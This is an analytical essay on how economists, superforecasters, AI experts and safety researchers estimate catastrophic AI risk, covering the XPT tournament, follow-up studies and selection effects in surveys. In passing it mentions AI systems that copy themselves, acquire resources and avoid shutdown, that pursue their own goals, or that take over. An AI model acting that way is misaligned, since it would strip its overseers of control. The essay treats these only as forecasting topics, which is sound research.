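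Jones also found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI would make people live much longer, because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra money does. In the crudest version of the calculation, someone with 40 years left who could have 80 instead would break even at a 50% risk of immediate death.

Other assumptions lead to much lower limits. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assumes that AI raises growth to 30% a year and that people are moderately averse to risk, and concludes that society should develop AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5% is about eighteen times that limit, but well below the limit in Jones's logarithmic model. Two economists who both accept the 5% estimate could therefore disagree about whether to develop AI, so an economist's position on AI policy is a poor guide to her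 estimate of catastrophe risk.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI regardless, and asks how much to pay for safety. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. How much to spend also depends on whether the money works. In Jones's model, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is:

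**effectiveness of spending × extinction risk × value of remaining life in years of consumption**

He suggests minimum values of 0.01, 1% and 180, which give 1.8%. An effectiveness of 0.01 means that spending 1% more reduces the risk by 0.01% of its current level. With his central assumptions, the best spending level is 15.8% of GDP. The average over many simulations is about 8%, but Gilson (2026) reports that the best amount is zero in about a third of them, because the risk is negligible or spending can't reduce it. The range is wide because nobody has measured how effective the spending would be.

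Jones doesn't regard catastrophe as nearly inevitable, and his case for large spending on AI risk doesn't need a high estimate. He cites the medians of 5% and 10% from the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, then uses 1% to be conservative. Someone who thinks the risk is only a fifth of the lower median could therefore still favour spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on reducing it. His argument assumes a level of risk, so it isn't independent evidence that AI is dangerous.

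Economic models can make concern about extinction a reason to speed up growth. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes one that Aschenbrenner published in 2020, in which richer societies spend more on safety. Faster growth makes each year more dangerous but shortens the dangerous period. A 1% annual risk for a century adds up to a 63% chance of extinction, whereas a 2% annual risk for 20 years adds up to 33%. The conclusion holds only if societies spend enough on safety once they are rich.

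Much of this work assumes that an AI with the wrong goals would harm people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) treats that as an open question and analyses what such a system would gain from harming or helping people. It applies economic reasoning to the probability of catastrophe itself, which most of the other models take from AI researchers.

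## Superforecasters and AI specialists

Economists mostly use other people's estimates of the probability of extinction. In the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months making and debating their own. The median AI expert put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Superforecasters' record of accurate predictions is a reason to trust the lower figure. But that record comes mostly from geopolitical questions that resolved within two years, and since 2022 superforecasters have underestimated AI progress more than the experts have.

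### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. Over four stages, they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. Each team also summarised its members' arguments. Hadshar, who reported the AI results with the institute, notes that participants could win prizes for good written explanations.

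For dates after 2030, participants could earn bonuses through reciprocal scoring. They predicted what both the experts and the superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored best. This rewards people for understanding how others reason, but someone who accurately predicts a mistaken consensus also scores well.

The experts applied to take part. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The experts included well-published AI researchers from leading university and company labs, and generalists who studied existential risk at think tanks. About 34 of the experts (42%) had been to an effective altruism meetup. That figure covers specialists in every threat, so the share among the 30 or so AI experts could be higher or lower.

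A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out another kind of selection. Superforecasters enter tournaments as a hobby, but it is odd for an AI researcher to spend months arguing with strangers about existential risk. Those who do may be unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone.

### What the two groups disagreed about

This table shows the median probabilities that AI will cause each event by each date. The XPT counted a human population below 5,000 as extinction.

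| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but the ratio fell to 37 for 2050 and 8 for 2100. The two groups therefore disagreed partly about how soon AI could become that dangerous. In a companion post on timelines, Hadshar reports that superforecasters expected an advanced AI system, defined by four tests, in 2060, while AI experts expected it in 2046, though only nine AI experts answered that question.

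Timing explains much less of the gap for 2100. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants how likely AGI was by 2070, and how likely human extinction was by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. The median superforecaster answered 13% and 1%, and the median AI expert 20% and 6%. Multiplying each pair gives a risk of 0.13% for the superforecasters and 1.2% for the experts. If the superforecasters adopted only the experts' timelines, their figure would rise to 0.2%. If they adopted only the experts' extinction estimate, it would rise to 0.78%. The calculation is rough because it multiplies medians and the second question covered extinction from any cause.

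Some of the gap may have little to do with AI. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear war and biological threats. According to figures that a reader took from the tournament report, experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55% and superforecasters at 0.074%, a ratio of 7.4. The ratio for AI was similar, at 7.9, though the gap in percentage points was far larger. A general belief that the world is fragile or a habit of avoiding very small probabilities could produce that pattern.

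The two groups still had similar spending priorities. Both gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks. The superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons slightly above AI only when the organisers asked them, after the tournament, to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on these risks.

### Why months of debate changed so little

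Few participants changed their minds during the XPT, although they could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence neutrally. They think it makes more sense if participants were seeking support for their existing beliefs, which is easier when no result will arrive in time to prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were.

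The second observation suggests a bias. The first is more ambiguous, because someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only after 2030 would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100.

Several participants gave more mundane reasons in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One recalled a team of a dozen people, mostly anonymous, who wrote hasty notes and often took more than a week to reply, by which time the participant had forgotten the details. Another said they had had many conversations that changed people's minds, but none in a comment thread. Half of the experts also dropped out, leaving the superforecasters with fewer specialists to argue with.

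The experts who stayed may not have made the best case for AI risk. One participant, Peter McCluskey, wrote that he had almost forgotten there were smart people who thought AI was mostly hype, and that he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before. He doubted they could absorb those arguments in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

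### Eight weeks with 22 people

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an exercise the institute ran in April and May 2023, in which a small group spent more time on a single subject. The researchers recruited eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The eleven "concerned" participants were safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of them.

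The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Participants debated online and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view. Most skeptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

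At the start, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.10% among skeptics and 25% among concerned participants. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said that, after the release of GPT-4, governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. Only one mentioned a better understanding of a relevant fact, how often other species died out after humans appeared. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

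Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, since both sides could summarise each other's arguments well. When asked whether people had needed longer, Karger said he saw no evidence that they would have agreed after 1,000 hours (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). But the skeptics were people whose estimates had stayed below 1% through the first tournament, so a typical superforecaster might be easier to persuade.

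Rosenberg and colleagues also tested whether the two sides disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030. With the participants, they produced about 250 ideas for "cruxes", short-term questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants estimated the long-term risk for each possible answer. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

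Karger explained in the interview why the effect was so small. The skeptics saw only about a 1% chance of such a finding, which would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%. Without it, their estimate would fall only to about 0.09%, because they already expected no such finding. Most of the convergence would therefore have to come from the other group.

Suppose a concerned participant starts at 25% and would move to 32% if METR found these abilities and to 22% if it didn't. Not finding them would narrow the gap with a skeptic by about 3 points, but finding them would widen it by about 6, because the concerned participant's estimate would rise by 7 points and the skeptic's by less than 1. As the Forecasting Research Institute notes, if one question could settle most of a disagreement this large, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

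The median skeptic and the median concerned participant gave similar chances, 90% and 88%, that AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450. The skeptics doubted that AI systems would often develop goals that threatened humanity, thought that killing everyone would remain difficult, and had more confidence in society's response.

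The skeptics gave low estimates even for a catastrophe that people in remote places could survive. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity, the medians were still 1% for the skeptics and 32% for the other group.

These disagreements came from different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants thought of the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on most continents, and they put more trust in long theoretical arguments. One reader of the institute's summary argued that this greater trust might have little to do with the people themselves, because anyone predicting an unprecedented event has to explain why the future will differ from the past, while a skeptic can point to the past.

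The word "skeptic" can also mislead. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### Scoring the first forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers, and the institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that came true:

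| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold medal was 2035, and the experts' was 2030.

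Each of the four results was only two to four times more likely under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters'. All four depend on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four. If they were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The four AI results had little influence on the overall score. With the squared penalty used in LEAP, for example, the experts' average penalty on those four would be 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82, but this would add only about 0.025 to the difference between their averages over all 38 questions.

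The superforecasters did better on some climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the experts predicted 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their AI forecasts more accurate and their climate forecasts less so. The experts' better AI forecasts may therefore reflect optimism about their own fields as well as knowledge of AI.

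Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk. When the institute sorted participants into four groups by accuracy, the more accurate groups were not consistently more or less worried about AI.

The test is also weak because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Individual forecasters, whether experts or superforecasters, failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change and another that extended the existing trend. The results therefore provide little evidence about who would notice a break in the trend.

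Like the four AI results, Todd's review of more recent forecasts favoured the experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which three-quarters of respondents gave human-level AI more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome. The survey's median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly right. People can therefore be very worried about AI and still make good short-term forecasts.

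### Biological risk

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts on biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic, deliberately or by accident, that kills more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the chance of such an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The generalists gave similar answers, so the large gap seen in the XPT did not appear for this smaller and nearer danger.

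Most participants in both groups expected AI to reach that level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model reached it by April 2025, shortly after they answered.

A later study by the institute tested whether skill on paper translates into skill in the laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in making a virus. It randomly assigned some to use only the internet and others to use AI models as well. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, compared the results with earlier predictions by 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists:

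| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell in between. About five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from AI, but it does show that even the superforecasters predicted too high a success rate for AI users. If the true rate were 16%, fewer than one in a hundred such experiments would have had so few AI users succeed.

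The differences between the groups of forecasters are less certain. The difference between superforecasters and all the experts was not statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, the superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst in more than 75% of the samples.

The experts expected more of AI than the superforecasters did, which proved more accurate for test scores but less accurate for what AI helped novices to do. An AI catastrophe would require both great ability and a way of turning it into harm in the physical world. An expert could be right about AI's abilities but too quick to assume that they can be turned into such harm.

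The two biology studies also raise doubts about conditional forecasts, which the search for cruxes relied on. In the first study, the median expert said the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI then matched them, but participants in the second study still gave a median of 0.3% for a similar epidemic in the same year. They were mostly different people and may have held different views, but the comparison suggests that people may change their estimates less than they say they will.

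Sixty-five people answered again after learning the experiment's results and seeing each other's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 9 raised it and 30 left it unchanged. Their estimates also moved closer together, unlike most of those in the XPT, where participants had only arguments to consider and no new experimental result.

### The argument from track record

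One reader of the institute's summary of the 2023 study argued for trusting the superforecasters because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. If such an argument fails to persuade smart people with a good record of prediction, the reader argued, it is probably not good enough to be an exception. The reader added that safety researchers have more at stake, because they are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%.

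Another argument for the lower figure is that the XPT participants who best predicted the other participants' forecasts were also the least worried. The median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, though the latter group contained only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts on this measure because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may simply know one another's views well, since they are a small community that often discusses forecasts.

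Evidence that superforecasters generally beat specialists is thinner than their reputation suggests. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the research, found few studies that compared the two. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. The review also rejects the popular claim that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts, because the study behind it tested a method of combining many people's forecasts.

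Some good forecasters give higher estimates. Several of the concerned participants in the 2023 study had strong public records on short-term questions. Forecasters on Metaculus, a site that has also done well in competitions, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.9% around the time of the XPT. This was five times the superforecasters' figure.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on much shorter-term questions. In a long-running competition that compared them with other forecasters, questions stayed open for an average of 214 days. A forecast made in 2022 about 2100 covers a period more than 100 times as long. Karger also points out that most of the evidence on how to forecast well comes from questions where the true probability lies between 20% and 80%. He doesn't know whether the XPT's estimates of extinction are too high or too low.

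A direct test would need many rare events. Suppose a superforecaster gave each of 100 independent events a 0.38% chance and an expert gave each a 3% chance. If none happened, the superforecaster would look better, because the probability of that result is 68% under the first forecast and 5% under the second. With only ten events, the probabilities would be 96% and 74%, too close to show which forecaster was better. Human extinction has no past cases to count, and many smaller disasters could happen without showing whether AI is likely to kill everyone.

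The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress are a reason to raise their estimates of catastrophe, but only modestly, given their own view of how dangerous AGI would be. Those who answered questions after the XPT gave a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, and 1% for extinction if AGI arrived by 2070. A superforecaster with these estimates who became certain of AGI by 2070 would therefore raise the first only about fourfold, to half of the 2% that the AI experts gave without assuming AGI. The shorter timelines that superforecasters gave in 2026 could therefore close only part of the gap. The rest depends on how dangerous AGI would be, which none of the 38 resolved questions tested.

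Combining the two groups' forecasts is another option. On the resolved questions, the median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Someone with no reason to favour either group could average the two groups' estimates of extinction by 2100, which gives 1.7%, or take the geometric mean, which gives 1.1%. Averaging protects against choosing the wrong group but doesn't help if both are wrong in the same direction, as they were about AI progress.

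Group labels also hide large differences between individuals. In late 2025, a quarter of LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on a set of hard programming problems by 2030, far above the median forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the panelists who were most accurate on such questions and see what else they believe. A similar problem is arising with AI forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how much their skill declines on less conventional ones.

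The next group of XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, though only five experts answered. If he has said so, the experts will have given the correct outcome nine times the probability that superforecasters did, but if he hasn't, there will be little difference between the superforecasters' 99% and the experts' 91%.

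## Safety researchers and the effect of prior selection

Safety researchers give higher catastrophe estimates than other machine-learning researchers, economists or superforecasters. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The machine-learning researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% for a similar outcome. People who already think AI is dangerous are far more likely to take up safety work, which could produce a gap this large even if the work changed nobody's mind. This selection doesn't show that their estimates are wrong, because some may have chosen the job because of evidence they had already studied.

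### Fifty-nine people at a summit

The 59 respondents were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival. Their mean estimate was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. A quarter answered 14% or less, a quarter 50% or more, and nine people (15%) at least 70%. The question didn't mention AI, so the answers also cover nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

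Respondents also understood "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. In the online discussion of the results, one safety researcher put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with a colleague who thought a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Together these figures imply about a 9% chance of extinction from such a takeover.

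The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone had put it to use. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance by 2033, and 73% of respondents gave it at least a 50% chance by the end of 2035. The definition included physical work, and one respondent said the date would have been one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs.

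The attendees agreed far more about when AGI would arrive than about how dangerous it would be. The middle half of their AGI dates fell between 2031 and 2036, while the middle half of their risk estimates ran from 14% to 50%. People with shorter timelines tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (0.25² ≈ 0.06). The field may therefore attract people who expect powerful AI soon more consistently than people who expect it to end badly.

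### Surveys of a wider group of specialists

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, including discrimination, fraud and AI that pursues its own goals. For each, they estimated the probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years, first if governments and companies did nothing new and then if they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

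| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Catastrophe within five years, nothing new | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

These estimates are much higher than the 0.35% chance that AI experts in the XPT gave of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030, but they cover far less severe harm. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The LEAP panel gave a 62% chance that AI would kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, which at a constant rate is about 18% in any five years. The risk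 specialists may not be much more worried than LEAP's experts about harm on this scale.

The study's recruitment probably favoured people who were already concerned about AI risk. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people who were in their database or nominated by other participants, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The remaining 109 or so participants came through professional networks or put themselves forward on a public form, so nobody knows how many others saw the request and ignored it. The researchers acknowledge that volunteers may worry more than other experts.

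Experts rated the severity only of risks in which they claimed expertise, which introduced a second round of selection. Just 34 people rated environmental harm, and on average they gave it a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe even with precautions. People who specialise in AI's environmental damage probably chose the subject because they consider the damage serious. However, specialists don't always rate their own subject as more serious than others do. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, but only twentieth when risks were ranked by their specialists' severity ratings. The study had nine participants from frontier labs, too few to show whether employers make a difference.

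An earlier survey, sent in August 2020 to 135 researchers at leading safety and governance organisations, received 75 replies. Respondents had to *assume* that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to three scenarios in which AI systems with the wrong goals take control or gradually displace human influence. The alternatives included deliberate misuse and war between humans. The survey did not measure the overall risk, though it is often mistaken for one that did, because a person who thought catastrophe almost impossible could have given the same answers as one who thought it almost certain.

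The replies show how little the field agreed even then. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, although the medians for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%. Respondents rated their own confidence at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

### The AI Futures Project

The shortest timelines from the safety field now come from the AI Futures Project, a small group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development by a large amount. They use the term for the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up AI and employ the best human team in the world. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar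 work would arrive before 2028.

Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029 at only 50%. They changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in their most aggressive forecast in August, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

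They then extrapolated from several measures, including how many of Anthropic's research tasks AI had automated and how much faster staff said it made them. Depending on the method, they forecast that the superhuman researcher would arrive between February 2027 and mid-2028. The methods are less independent than this range suggests, because most rely on data from a single company. Lifland and colleagues warn that the staff reports may be too optimistic.

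Prior selection can explain why people who organise their careers around fast AI progress have short timelines, but not why those timelines shortened between August and November, when the group's membership was much the same. That change must have come from new evidence or from how they interpreted it. They seem to respond readily to signs of acceleration. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, and noted that the group had promised to update in both directions. A good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision, so a long run of revisions in one direction would suggest that she had been reacting too slowly.

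Mowshowitz (2026), who also blogs as thezvi, makes roughly this complaint in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thinks many people should have shortened their timelines months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI described their own pace of development. But he puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are now overreacting. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months. The summit attendees answered in February, nine months before these changes, so their median of 2033 may no longer reflect their views.

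### How selection creates a gap

Suppose there are 10,000 AI researchers. Of these, 9,000 put the risk of catastrophe at 2% and 1,000 put it at 30%, which gives a mean of 4.8%. Now suppose that worried researchers are 20 times as likely as the others to take up safety work, so that 20% of them do, compared with 1% of the rest. The new safety field has 200 worried members and 90 unworried ones. Its mean estimate is:

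**(200 × 30% + 90 × 2%) / 290 = 21.3%**

The 9,710 researchers who stay behind have a mean estimate of 4.3%. Although nobody in the example has changed their estimate, a survey would find a gap of 17 percentage points between the two groups' means, and a wider gap between their medians, which are 30% and 2%.

Selection continues after people choose a career. Employers choose among applicants, organisers choose whom to invite to events, and invitees choose whether to answer a survey. Each choice multiplies the ratio of worried to unworried people by a further factor. The table extends the example to these later stages, using milder preferences made up for illustration.

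| Stage | Advantage of worried people | Share who are worried | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All researchers | – | 10% | 4.8% |
| Choose safety work | 20 times | 69% | 21.3% |
| Get a job | 1.5 times | 77% | 23.5% |
| Receive an invitation | 2 times | 87% | 26.3% |
| Answer the survey | 1.5 times | 91% | 27.5% |

Career choice has by far the largest effect here, but several small preferences combined can have nearly as large an effect. If worried people had only a twofold advantage at each of the four stages, their total advantage would be sixteenfold and the final mean would be 20%.

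Real researchers hold a whole range of views. A slightly more realistic assumption is that the chance of ending up at the summit is proportional to a person's estimate, so someone who answers 30% is 15 times as likely to be there as someone who answers 2%. In that case:

**mean at the summit = mean of all researchers + variance / mean of all researchers**

The mean among the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues was 16.2%. If their answers had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, the formula gives 16.2 + 17²/16.2 = 34%, the same as the summit's actual mean. The true standard deviation is probably at least that large, since a mean of 16.2% with a median of 5% requires many very high answers. Selection from the existing range of opinion could therefore account for the whole gap in means, though the calculation can't show that it did. The comparison is also imperfect because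 many summit attendees weren't machine-learning researchers, and attendees were asked about catastrophe from any cause.

### Invitations and replies

*Summit on Existential Security 2023* (Labenz and Thomson, 2023) explains how the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the summit, chose guests for an earlier edition. A committee of eight advisers picked people for about 160 places, based on their work and how much they could help other attendees. The organisers also asked about 25 people to recommend others in their networks who were less well known elsewhere in the community. This probably brought in new people, but people tend to know others who share their views. Labenz and Thomson also said they weren't trying to gather whoever was doing the most valuable work. That is reasonable for a conference, but it makes the guest list a poor sample of the field.

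When the results of the 2026 survey appeared online, commenters argued about whom they represented. One complained that the organisers had invited people who largely shared the outlook of effective altruism and its office hubs in Berkeley and Oxford, which he thought accounted for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Before polling the guests, the organisers had also circulated essays by prominent members urging more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power. In the poll, 43 of the 59 guests wanted more resources for that problem. The commenter said that presenting this as agreement among the field's leaders gave more prominence to people who already had plenty.

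An organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects for certain views, but thought the essays had mattered less than the critic supposed. The organiser said that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the essays, that attendees' votes soon determined which essays were prominent, and that the survey came about partly because people disagreed over priorities. The organiser also thought the results showed a wide range of opinion, which is clearly true of the risk estimates at least.

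Another commenter listed five groups that he thought were outside the summit's main circle: people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study how many AI systems and institutions interact, and staff at Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five had decent representation. It is unclear which way a fuller guest list would have moved the median. MIRI's five respondents in Bensinger's 2021 survey had a mean estimate of 80%, so more guests from MIRI would have raised the median, while more academics would probably have lowered it. In the worked example, removing the invitation and survey stages lowers the mean only from 27.5% to 23.5%, because career choice has already selected for worried people.

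The choice to respond matters in wider surveys too. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who weren't concerned about AI risk hadn't opened the questionnaire and would have answered differently. LEAP could reweight its answers using its list of invitees, but nobody has a list of everyone who considered a career in AI safety and decided against it. The published summit results are further limited to people who agreed to share their answers.

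### Selection among optimists and sceptics

Selection affects everyone with a view about AI, though critics usually raise it against people who are worried. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that the shortage of doubters in the field makes most public predictions of human-level AI too early, apparently by decades, and that the bias is stronger among people who work on AGI. AI Impacts wrote this before the recent advances, which mostly came sooner than people expected. People who expected little from AI would rarely have joined a frontier lab, so a poll of lab staff can't show how convincing engineers in general find the case for fast progress.

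Selection can raise or lower the average estimate of catastrophic risk at a lab. Suppose half of all engineers expect AGI soon, and of these, 70% put the risk at 5% and 30% put it at 40%. The other half think AGI is remote and put the risk at 1%. The mean for all engineers is about 8%. If the lab recruits only engineers who expect AGI soon, and the most worried of them are half as likely to join, its staff will have a mean of about 11%. That is higher than the mean for all engineers, but lower than the 15.5% mean for all engineers who expect AGI soon. If the most worried refuse to join at all, the lab's mean falls to 5%, below the mean for all engineers.

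Selection also affects which timelines are published. AI Impacts (2015) gives the example of ten hypothetical authors writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the 21st century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, while the others will describe a world without it and may never appear in a list of predictions. The ten dates average about 2050, but the listed ones average about 2025, even though no author exaggerated.

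People who consider AI risk negligible have little reason to study it full-time, so the specialists who know the arguments for it best include few people who reject them. People worried mainly about AI's present-day harms, who often doubt that AGI is close, tend to call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

Selection also occurs when researchers leave the field. If 100 of the 200 worried safety researchers in the first example lowered their estimates to 2% and stayed, the field's mean would fall from 21% to 12%. If those 100 took other jobs, a survey of the remaining researchers would show a mean of 17%, and would miss some of the disagreement that the evidence had produced.

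### Does selection make an estimate worthless?

A worried safety researcher's estimate can be informative if the researcher took the job for a good reason, though some people dismiss such estimates because only worried people would take the job. Suppose an engineer inspects a bridge, finds cracks and joins a campaign to close it. Her colleagues in the campaign all think the bridge is unsafe, but their agreement proves little because the campaign attracted only people who already thought so. The inspection that led her to join is still evidence that the bridge is unsafe.

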